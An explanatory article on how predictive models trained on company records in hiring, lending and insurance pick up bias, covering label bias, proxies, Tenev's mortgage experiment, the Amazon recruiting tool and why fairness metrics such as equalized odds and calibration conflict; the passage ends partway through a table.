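# Detecting and reducing bias in AI models trained on company records

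## How does a model trained on company records become biased?

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer model to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. It matters most when companies use models to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to and what to charge for insurance. Many of these models are trained on company records, which are stored data on past applicants, customers or employees, the decisions the company made about them, and what happened afterward. The model uses these records to predict how new cases will turn out. If the records reflect discrimination or measure the wrong thing, the model can repeat the fault for every new person it scores. Such faults have legal consequences when they disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

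The practice is widespread in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from a single vendor. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US employment-discrimination standards. For Asian applicants the figure was about 15%.

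### How a model learns from records

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of them on the résumé alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

To train a model to screen résumés, a firm needs a table with one row per past applicant. Most columns hold variables, which are facts available when the person applied, such as degrees, field of study, earlier employers, internships, and whether a current employee referred them. One column holds the label, the recorded result that the model has to predict. Li and colleagues used "hired" as the label, meaning that the applicant received an offer after the interview and accepted it. A different label, such as a later performance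 rating, would have produced a different model.

In the simplest common type of model, logistic regression, each variable x gets a weight w, and the weighted sum becomes a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and  score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. The usual measure adds a penalty of −log(score) for every past applicant labeled "hired" and −log(1 − score) for every other applicant, so the penalty rises steeply as a score moves away from its label. A program computes the total penalty, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats until the total stops falling. Suppose the final weights are −2.5 for w₀, 0.8 for a referral and 0.6 for an internship. An applicant with both has z = −1.1 and a score of 0.25, a predicted one-in-four chance that an interview ends in a hire. An applicant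 with neither scores 0.08.

The firm then picks a cutoff score. If it can interview 5% of applicants, it uses the score that only the top 5% reach. More elaborate models, such as large collections of decision trees or neural networks, replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula, but they are also trained to match the labels. The calculation treats patterns that come from skill and patterns that come from prejudice the same way. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the computer has to take its training examples as the truth.

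### Disparity and bias

Li and colleagues fitted such a model to the firm's records from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on later applicants. They estimated that 32% of the people it picked for interview would have been hired, against 10% of those the recruiters picked. The share of interviewees who were women rose, but the share who were Black or Hispanic fell from 9.4% to 4.2%, although they made up about 13% of applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants' selection rate (the share of a group that receives the favourable decision) fell from roughly 70% of everyone else's rate to about 30%.

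That gap is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Bias is a disparity that the purpose of the decision cannot justify, or a distortion in the data that produces such a disparity. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), a research note for the UK's financial regulator, defines bias in much the same way and gives an example of a difference that may be justified. Insurance prices may differ between a mostly rural group and a mostly urban one for reasons related to risk.

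Li and colleagues built a second model whose results weaken a possible argument that the fall to 4.2% isn't bias because the first model simply found the people most likely to be hired. The second model gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, and 24.3% of the people it chose were Black or Hispanic. An estimated 27% of its choices would have been hired, at most five percentage points below the first model's rate, so the first model evidently passed over plenty of good candidates.

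US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that burdens one group more and lacks sufficient business justification. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, summarizes the first as "formal" or "intentional" discrimination and the second as "unjustified" or "avoidable" discrimination. A model can have a disparate impact without anyone at the firm intending it, and most of the causes of bias described below require no ill will from the model's builders.

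### Six routes into the model

The simplest way for a model to become biased is to be trained on labels that record past human decisions. If a firm trains a model to predict whom its recruiters invited, the model learns to reproduce the recruiters' choices, including their prejudices. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges; a model fitted to those decisions will rate graduates of those colleges lower. Something similar happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1980s, as *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) recounts. An employee watched the human selectors for several years and adjusted an admissions program until its choices resembled theirs. He ended up giving negative weights to women and to "non-Caucasian" applicants. A fitted model can arrive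 at similar weights without anyone entering them by hand. The ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect this bias, as Barocas notes, because it treats the old decisions as the right answers, so a model that faithfully copies a prejudiced selector scores well.

Li and colleagues' label also has this problem, because "hired" depends on a vote by the interviewers, who grade candidates on cultural fit as well as technical skill and communication.

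Other labels record the wrong outcome. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe a factory that monitors one group of workers more closely than the rest. Supervisors catch more of that group's mistakes, so a model trained on recorded mistakes will rate the group as worse workers even if everyone errs equally often. Labels that are systematically wrong for one group are called label bias. Random errors in labels tend to average out with enough data, but errors that lean against one group remain however much data the firm collects. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable and attributes the risk of discrimination to this second kind of error. A poorly chosen measure does similar damage. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides which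 cash machines to remove by the amount of money people withdraw. Poorer, older and disabled customers may take out small sums to manage a weekly budget, so the machines they rely on seem less needed. Counting withdrawals instead would avoid much of this problem.

Company records also lack outcomes for the people the company turned away. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. Outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, the records have outcomes for about 5% of applicants. The missing outcomes affect testing as well as training. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025),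 researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misstates both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when a firm has outcomes only for the people it hired, a model trained on them can favour the group the firm rejected more often. In an invented example, all applicants have identical résumés, but half of each racial group has some quality that managers notice and nobody writes down. Of those with the quality, 80% do well in the job, compared with 40% of those without it. Managers hire every white applicant but only the Black applicants who have the quality. Among the people hired, 60% of the white employees and 80% of the Black employees then do well, so a model trained on job performance will favour Black applicants. If the modeller instead counts everyone the firm did not hire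 as a failure, the Black success rate drops to 40%, and the model favours white applicants. The model's preference for the group rejected more often depends on managers setting a higher bar for that group out of prejudice, on their seeing things the records leave out, and on an outcome measured without bias. Where those conditions fail, or where the label is the hiring decision itself, the model can reproduce the firm's bias against that group.

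A model can also become biased because it has too few records of some groups. The firm Li and colleagues studied hired about 500 people over the whole period, and under 5% of them were Black or Hispanic, so a model would have fewer than 30 examples of successful Black or Hispanic candidates to learn from. A shortage of records does the most harm when the signs of promise differ between groups. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from the more numerous younger employees who also do well. Because predicting the majority correctly improves the model's fit most, the model learns little about the older workers' strengths. The same problem can arise in consumer finance. In a hypothetical case from Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, a firm learns spending patterns from a banking app with mainly male customers and then predicts women's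 spending badly.

A firm can have plenty of records and still predict less accurately for one group, because the variables it records contain less information about that group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million US consumers to data on mortgages, lenders and demographics, and tested how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. The gap barely narrowed when they fitted a separate model for each group or gave the disadvantaged groups more weight. Much of it arose because these applicants' files had few loans, short histories and little variety of accounts. Such a file gives a lender little evidence that a good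 borrower will repay. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would have cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Similarly, in hiring, a university's reputation reveals little about capable people who never had the chance to attend a famous one.

Finally, a model can become biased even when its training records are accurate. Discrimination elsewhere can cause groups to differ in their base rates, the share of each group whose recorded label is favourable. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, which sold employers predictions of which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. In cities with segregated housing, distance is also a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Suresh and Guttag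 call this kind of bias historical bias and stress that it persists even with perfect measurement and sampling. Disparity and bias are hardest to tell apart in this case, because the employer did not segregate the city and does save money when staff stay longer.

### The Amazon recruiting model

The best-known case in hiring is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014, which Dastin (2018) described for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years. The system rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and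 résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the models to neutralise those terms, but could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the system recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Dastin relied on five people familiar with the work. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

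The fact that most of the résumés came from men cannot fully explain why Amazon's models penalised the word "women's", though Fortune (2018) and most other accounts give that explanation. A shortage of women makes a model's estimates for women unreliable, but it does not consistently lower the scores of résumés containing the word. Those résumés must have had worse labels, or the models must have scored people by their resemblance to the typical past applicant. Dastin does not state what label Amazon used, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

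### What a firm can see in its own data

A firm that knows who belongs to which group can detect a shortage of records by counting them. To detect weak variables, it can train the model on growing portions of its records and track the error for the smaller group. If the error keeps falling, records from more people in that group would help. If it levels off well above the error for everyone else, the firm needs better information about each person, and extra records will do little. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the two causes along these lines and argue that collecting data is preferable to constraining the model in both cases.

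These checks compare scores with labels, so they are only as good as the labels. Missing outcomes are visible as blanks, but the correct values cannot be determined from the table. Discriminatory decisions and mismeasured outcomes may leave no visible mark, because the table contains no other standard of correctness against which to check the labels. Suresh and Guttag give the example of two engineers. One has a smile detector that works badly on women, and it improves when she adds many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for a job. Adding more women to his data changes nothing, because his labels are human ratings and the new ratings have the same bias.

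A difference in base rates between groups is especially hard to interpret. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts two assumptions a modeller can make about it. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reflect people's real qualities fairly, so a gap between groups is a gap in those qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, and the gap comes from how they were measured. The same records can fit both assumptions, so to choose between them a firm has to find out how its managers gave their ratings, whom its supervisors watched and why it turned people away.

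## Is it enough to leave race and sex out of the data?

The most common first proposal for preventing bias is to delete protected attributes from the records before training. Researchers call the result a blind model, and the idea behind it "fairness through unawareness". A blind model gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race or sex, but past discrimination can still affect scores because other variables can carry the same information. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), Nicholas Tenev of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, tested how much discrimination a blind model can reproduce.

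### The mortgage experiment

US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their ethnicity, but the law forbids them to base decisions on it. This makes mortgages one of the few kinds of lending where researchers can use recorded ethnicity to check a model trained without it. Tenev used 2,067,993 applications from 2018 for conventional 30-year home-purchase loans. Hispanic or Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the total. Lenders had denied 9.5% of them and 6.2% of everyone else.

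Nobody knows how many of those denials were discriminatory, so Tenev added a known amount of discrimination. He switched randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until the group's denial rate had doubled to about 19%, adding roughly 14,000 false denials. He left all other decisions unchanged.

Tenev then used 80% of the falsified records to train a model that predicts the lender's decision. He used XGBoost, a program that builds a prediction from hundreds of small decision trees. The model's inputs were the applicant's credit score, income and debts, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, several facts about the property, and the state and county, but not the applicant's ethnicity. He tested the model on the other 20%, choosing a cutoff that would deny about 7.2% of all applicants, the overall denial rate in the falsified data.

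The blind model denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants and 6.4% of everyone else. The denial rate for Hispanic applicants was 19.3% in the falsified records and 9.5% in the original ones.

### How other variables stand in for ethnicity

Because Tenev chose the false denials at random, no variable could predict which Hispanic applicants would get one. The model could only pick up that people who resembled Hispanic applicants were denied more often. For any set of permitted variables x, the best prediction a blind model can make is an average over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the people with those variables:

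P(denied | x) = P(Hispanic | x) × P(denied | x, Hispanic) + P(other | x) × P(denied | x, other)

Suppose that lenders deny 6% of applicants with certain finances, and that false denials raise this to 16% for Hispanic applicants. A model given each applicant's county but not their ethnicity predicts a 14% chance of denial in a county where 80% of these applicants are Hispanic, and 6.5% in a county where 5% are. The applicants' finances are the same, so the county is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. Non-Hispanic applicants in the first county also get the 14% prediction.

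A single variable can reveal which group a person belongs to. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that the entry "husband" in the family relationship column of a widely used census dataset identifies men. Several variables that reveal little separately can also reveal a person's group when combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives the example of the items in a person's browsing history. Free text is even harder to clean. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, removed explicit mentions of gender from synthetic CVs and converted the text into numbers with nine language models. Removing the mentions greatly reduced the information about gender in the numbers but did not eliminate it.

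Flexible models are better at combining weak clues. A collection of decision trees can give a combination of property type and county its own effect, beyond the effect of each alone, which a simple weighted sum cannot do. Whether a blind model reproduces bias therefore depends on the data and the model, as Tenev acknowledges. Blindness sometimes appears to work. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022), most of the credit models built without gender passed tests for differences between men and women, although some highly non-linear models still failed. Passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness because, as Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a test can miss a real gap when the sample is small.

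### Deleting the proxies too

Many lenders also remove other suspect variables. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US financial institutions do this. Institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, with red for those they ban from models. When a finished model shows a disparity, they usually remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Participants broadly agreed that this no longer works for complex models.

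Deleting a proxy for race or sex, such as the county, may not remove the bias, because the remaining variables can make up for it. Property values and building types, for example, still differ between neighbourhoods. A proxy also often has a legitimate use. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but they also predict repayment, and lenders and regulators accept them. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that the two most influential predictors in its credit data, the credit limit and a recent bill, both carried considerable information about gender. A lender that deleted every such variable would have little left to judge applicants by.

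Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, asked technology companies to suggest fairer versions of several credit models. Dropping the variables that contributed most to disparities did not make the models fairer, and it often made them considerably less accurate.

Deleting a proxy does not always reduce accuracy much. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, examined a model that predicts from Californian census data whether someone earns over $50,000. About 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample, so low education was a proxy for that group. Deleting education lowered the model's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma then kept the variable but shifted each person's value by an amount calculated from their other variables, so that no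 range of values would single out the group. One version reduced the group's share in the most revealing range to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. But this method adjusts one variable at a time, and combinations of the others can still reveal the group.

### Three corrections

Tenev tested three corrections that keep most of the variables and use ethnicity to decide how much weight to give them. All three require data on ethnicity for training, which may raise its own legal problems, but not for scoring new applicants.

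To average over groups, the modeller first trains a model with ethnicity included. The model can then attribute the false denials to ethnicity, and so attribute less of their effect to county. For each applicant, the modeller draws an ethnicity at random from the whole population 500 times and averages the resulting predictions. With two groups, the prediction for a Hispanic applicant gets a weight of about 7%, and the prediction for anyone else gets 93%. In the invented example, everyone with those finances now gets a risk of 6.7%, whichever county they live in.

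To take the most favourable prediction, the modeller uses the same model to predict each applicant's risk of denial twice, once as if the applicant were Hispanic and once as if not, and keeps the lower risk, which is 6% in the example. This approves anyone whom the model would have denied only because of ethnicity.

The penalty method trains the program to minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for any association between its predictions and ethnicity. Someone has to choose how heavily the penalty counts. Tenev set the weight at 0.2 and called the choice somewhat arbitrary, since a firm in this position has no correct decisions to tune it against.

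The AUC in the table below measures how well each model separates denied applications from approved ones. Tenev could calculate it against the original decisions as well as the falsified ones.

| | Hispanic applicants denied | Others denied | AUC, original decisions | AUC, falsified records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 | 0.776 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 | 0.770 |
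| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 | 0.770 |
| Penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Falsified records | 19.3% | 6.2% | | |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | | |

Averaging and taking the most favourable prediction each cut the Hispanic denial rate by almost four percentage points compared with the blind model. Neither method could be expected to restore the original rates exactly, because the cutoff made every model deny about 7.2% of applicants, while lenders had denied 6.5%.

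The penalty came closest to the original Hispanic denial rate of 9.5%, but it did not accurately undo the false denials. Of all the methods, it caught the fewest applications that lenders had really denied and turned down the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had really approved. A less accurate model spreads its denials more evenly across applicants, which narrows the gap between groups whether or not the right people benefit. Some applicants may then receive loans they cannot repay.

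Accuracy would have been a poor guide to which models reduced bias. Measured against the original decisions, the blind and averaged models have almost the same AUC, even though their denial rates for Hispanic applicants differ by nearly four percentage points. A real lender would have only the falsified records, and measured against those, the blind model has a slightly higher AUC than either of the two corrections that worked best.

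Averaging and taking the most favourable prediction gave similar results because the added bias was so strong that the non-Hispanic prediction was the more favourable one for 97% of Hispanic applicants. The two methods can differ when the same facts mean different things in different groups. Among applicants with debt payments above 80% of income, for instance, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others. Averaging gives a small minority roughly the majority's prediction, so a lender using it can turn down people who are good risks according to the full model. Taking the most favourable prediction avoids this, but it makes the predictions too favourable overall. If the modeller scales them back down, the gap in denial rates may be wider than with the blind model.

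### When the bias runs through neighbourhood

In a further experiment, Tenev imitated lenders who avoid certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. He started with the census tracts that had the highest share of Hispanic residents and switched approvals to denials there until he had as many false denials as before. Some of these false denials went to non-Hispanic applicants. The blind model reproduced this bias too, although its only location data was the applicant's county, a much larger area than a tract.

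Taking the most favourable prediction now worked much less well, leaving in place two thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. The method depends on lenders having treated some group better in otherwise similar cases, but in these neighbourhoods they had turned down everyone. Taking the most favourable prediction across every county as well would not have helped, because almost any applicant would be approved in at least one county.

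Averaging worked much better when Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. The model then approved most of the falsely denied applicants and still denied a considerable share of those whom lenders had actually denied. But averaging over county also removed the legitimate information it had added to the prediction. A firm also has to know, or correctly guess, which variable the discrimination operated through.

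### How far the results carry

The false denials were artificial, and real discrimination may follow messier patterns than a random draw or a list of census tracts. Tenev reports no confidence intervals, so a difference between AUCs of 0.784 and 0.785 may be due to chance. He knew exactly how he had altered the original decisions, but he did not establish that they were fair before he altered them.

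Other research suggests that any discrimination in the original decisions was small compared with what Tenev added. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, found that differences in creditworthiness explain part of the gaps in mortgage approval and pricing, but that the remaining gaps are economically meaningful. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), which uses confidential application data, puts the unexplained gap in denials at one or two percentage points and attributes at least some of it to risks missing from the data. By comparison, Tenev added nearly ten points. None of his corrections addresses discrimination elsewhere, such as in pay, that lowers applicants' income or credit scores before they apply.

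### Evidence from companies

A 2025 settlement, in which the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, shows how the problem may arise in practice. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, until September 2017 Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleges that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the variable's influence remained in the records after Earnest stopped using it. Earnest denies the allegations.

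Huang and Hooker looked for proxies in the premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. Their test fits the prices twice, once with the protected attribute and once without it, and checks whether the weight on another variable shifts. A shift suggests that the variable was partly standing in for the attribute. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that shift treats the two fits as independent, although both use the same prices. It therefore overstates the uncertainty, and it flagged none of the insurers. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift also exceeded the study's threshold for size. The data describe zip codes, not individual customers, so the results are better evidence about the test than about any one insurer.

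Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had more detailed data on 79,251 personal loans from a US online lender, including every variable in its risk model. The lender withheld its own scores, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same variables to predict default. They compared groups using race and gender that the lender had estimated from borrowers' names. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group.

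These labels record repayment rather than a loan officer's opinion, so the errors need not come from prejudiced decisions. The averaging in the formula above can produce them on its own. A blind model gives a woman the average risk of all the men and women with files like hers, which overstates her risk if the women among them default less often. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors and barely changed the AUC, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667. In a simulation, the corrected model approved 1.5 percentage points more women and 3 points fewer Black applicants. Leaving out race and gender had therefore disadvantaged women and favoured Black borrowers, and a lender would have missed both effects unless it examined its results by group.

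## What do fairness metrics measure, and why do they conflict?

Fairness metrics compare a model's results across groups. One metric compares the share of each group that a firm approves, another compares how often the firm turns down people who would have done well, and a third compares how the people it approved turned out. Researchers have proposed many others. A model can do well on one metric and badly on another, and some combinations of metrics can't be satisfied together unless the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes.

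### A loan example

Suppose a lender's model assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 500 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 200 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In each group, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay, which is its true positive rate (TPR). Of the people it approves in each group, 80% repay, which is its precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).

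All the other figures follow from these. In group A, the model approves 400 good borrowers, who make up 80% of its approvals. It therefore approves 500 people, 100 of whom default. In group B, it approves 160 good borrowers and 40 who default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, turned down | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 40 |
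| Would default, turned down | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the model's approval rate among applicants who would default. The lender in this example, unlike a real one, knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Comparing selection rates

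Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

It suits the complaint that a firm rarely picks people from one group. The loan model misses it by 30 percentage points.

The four-fifths rule divides the same two rates:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The ratio here is 20/50 = 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the rule requires. The rule comes from US employment law, but according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), it has become a general convention in fairness research. A ratio and a difference can give opposite impressions. Selection rates of 1% and 0.7% fail the rule with a gap of 0.3 percentage points, while rates of 95% and 77% pass with a gap of 18 percentage points.

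Neither measure accounts for which people the firm selects. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a firm can reach demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. This can happen by accident when the firm has little data on one of the groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a firm could also do it deliberately, choosing poor candidates from a group to make the group look bad. Hardt, Price and Srebro also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay, 500 in one group and 200 in the other, would still have a ratio of 0.4.

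### Comparing error rates

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Equal opportunity is a suitable metric for testing the complaint that a lender rejects good borrowers from one group more often than good borrowers from another. The loan model passes because good borrowers in both groups have an 80% chance of approval. But equal opportunity doesn't measure how the model treats people who would default.

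Equalized odds covers them too, by also requiring equal false positive rates:

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B)

The loan model fails this test because someone who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. It is unclear which group this harms, because defaulters in group A got loans that similar people in group B did not, but they also suffered the consequences of defaulting. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that these include fees, penalties and less access to future credit.

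Testers often reduce equalized odds to one number by averaging the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. The formula in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an average gap of 7.5 points for the loan model. This average can hide differences between groups, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a model could have a true positive rate of 80% for group A and 70% for group B, and a false positive rate of 20% for group A and 30% for group B. Its average gap would be zero, although it makes more mistakes of both kinds in group B.

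### Comparing precision and scores

Equal precision, or predictive parity, compares how approved people turn out:

P(would repay | approved, group A) = P(would repay | approved, group B)

If approved borrowers from group B repaid more often than those from group A, applicants in group B might complain that the lender held them to a higher standard. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that in hiring, equal precision means the men and women a firm hires are equally likely to be skilled. The calculation leaves out good applicants whom the firm rejected. If the lender approved only ten people from group B and eight repaid, its precision would still be 80%, but it would have rejected 192 of the group's 200 good borrowers.

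Calibration makes a similar comparison at every score s:

P(would repay | score s, group A) = P(would repay | score s, group B)

A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same probability of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. Some definitions also require this probability to equal the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example of poor calibration from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who scored seven in a Florida county, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who treated defendants with the same score alike would have been too harsh on the women.

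Suppose the loan model scores each applicant's chance of repaying as 80%, 20% or 4%, and the lender approves everyone with a score of 80%.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom repay | Group B applicants | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 750 | 30 |

These scores are calibrated, but calibration does not require a lender to use everything it knows about an applicant. The lender could instead give everyone in group B a score of 20%, the group's base rate. The scores would still be calibrated, but the lender would turn down the whole group, including 160 good borrowers it currently approves. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken this kind of strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood, in which a lender ignores applicants' own incomes and credit histories.

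### Comparing individuals

All of these metrics compare groups, so none of them can settle the complaint that someone with nearly the same finances got a loan and the applicant did not. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the loan. M(x) gives applicant x's chances of approval and refusal, and D measures the distance between two such sets of chances. With the simplest choice of D, two applicants 0.1 apart can differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of approval. A strict cutoff violates this because it gives people just above it a 100% chance and people just below it none. A useful model therefore usually needs some randomness.

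The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. If d relies on a biased credit score, the model can treat equally good borrowers differently and still pass the fairness test. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organization might propose it.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness*, requires a decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. For someone in group A with record x:

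P(approved, had they been in A | x, A) = P(approved, had they been in B | x, A)

Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects things such as neighbourhood, schooling and income. The modeller estimates an applicant's unrecorded background factors, changes the group, recalculates everything that depends on it and compares the two decisions. Changing only the entry for race and running the model again is not enough, because every blind model passes that test. A blind model can fail the fuller test if it relies on, say, a neighbourhood where the applicant would not have lived as a member of the other group.

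The result of a counterfactual fairness test depends on the causal model, and two reasonable models can give different answers. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the effort gains little, because every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this equivalence and defends counterfactual fairness as a refusal to accept a group's disadvantages as inevitable.

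### Why the metrics conflict

The modern debate about these conflicts began with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high risk reoffended equally often in both groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ, equal precision makes unequal error rates unavoidable.

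The proof uses an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision. In a group with base rate p, approved good borrowers make up p × TPR of all applicants, and approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters for each approved good borrower. Therefore:

(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

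For group A, this gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%. For group B, it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%. The selection rate is p × TPR/PPV, which is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the right-hand side differs only in p/(1 − p). That factor is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. No choice of variables or training method can change this. The false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates, the model never approves a defaulter, or the model never approves a good borrower. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision required unequal error rates.

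The lender can still choose which metrics to equalize. The table gives the rates for group A and then group B.

| Metrics made equal | TPR | FPR | Precision | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and TPR (the original model) | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 50%, 20% |
| Precision and FPR | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 12.5%, 20% |
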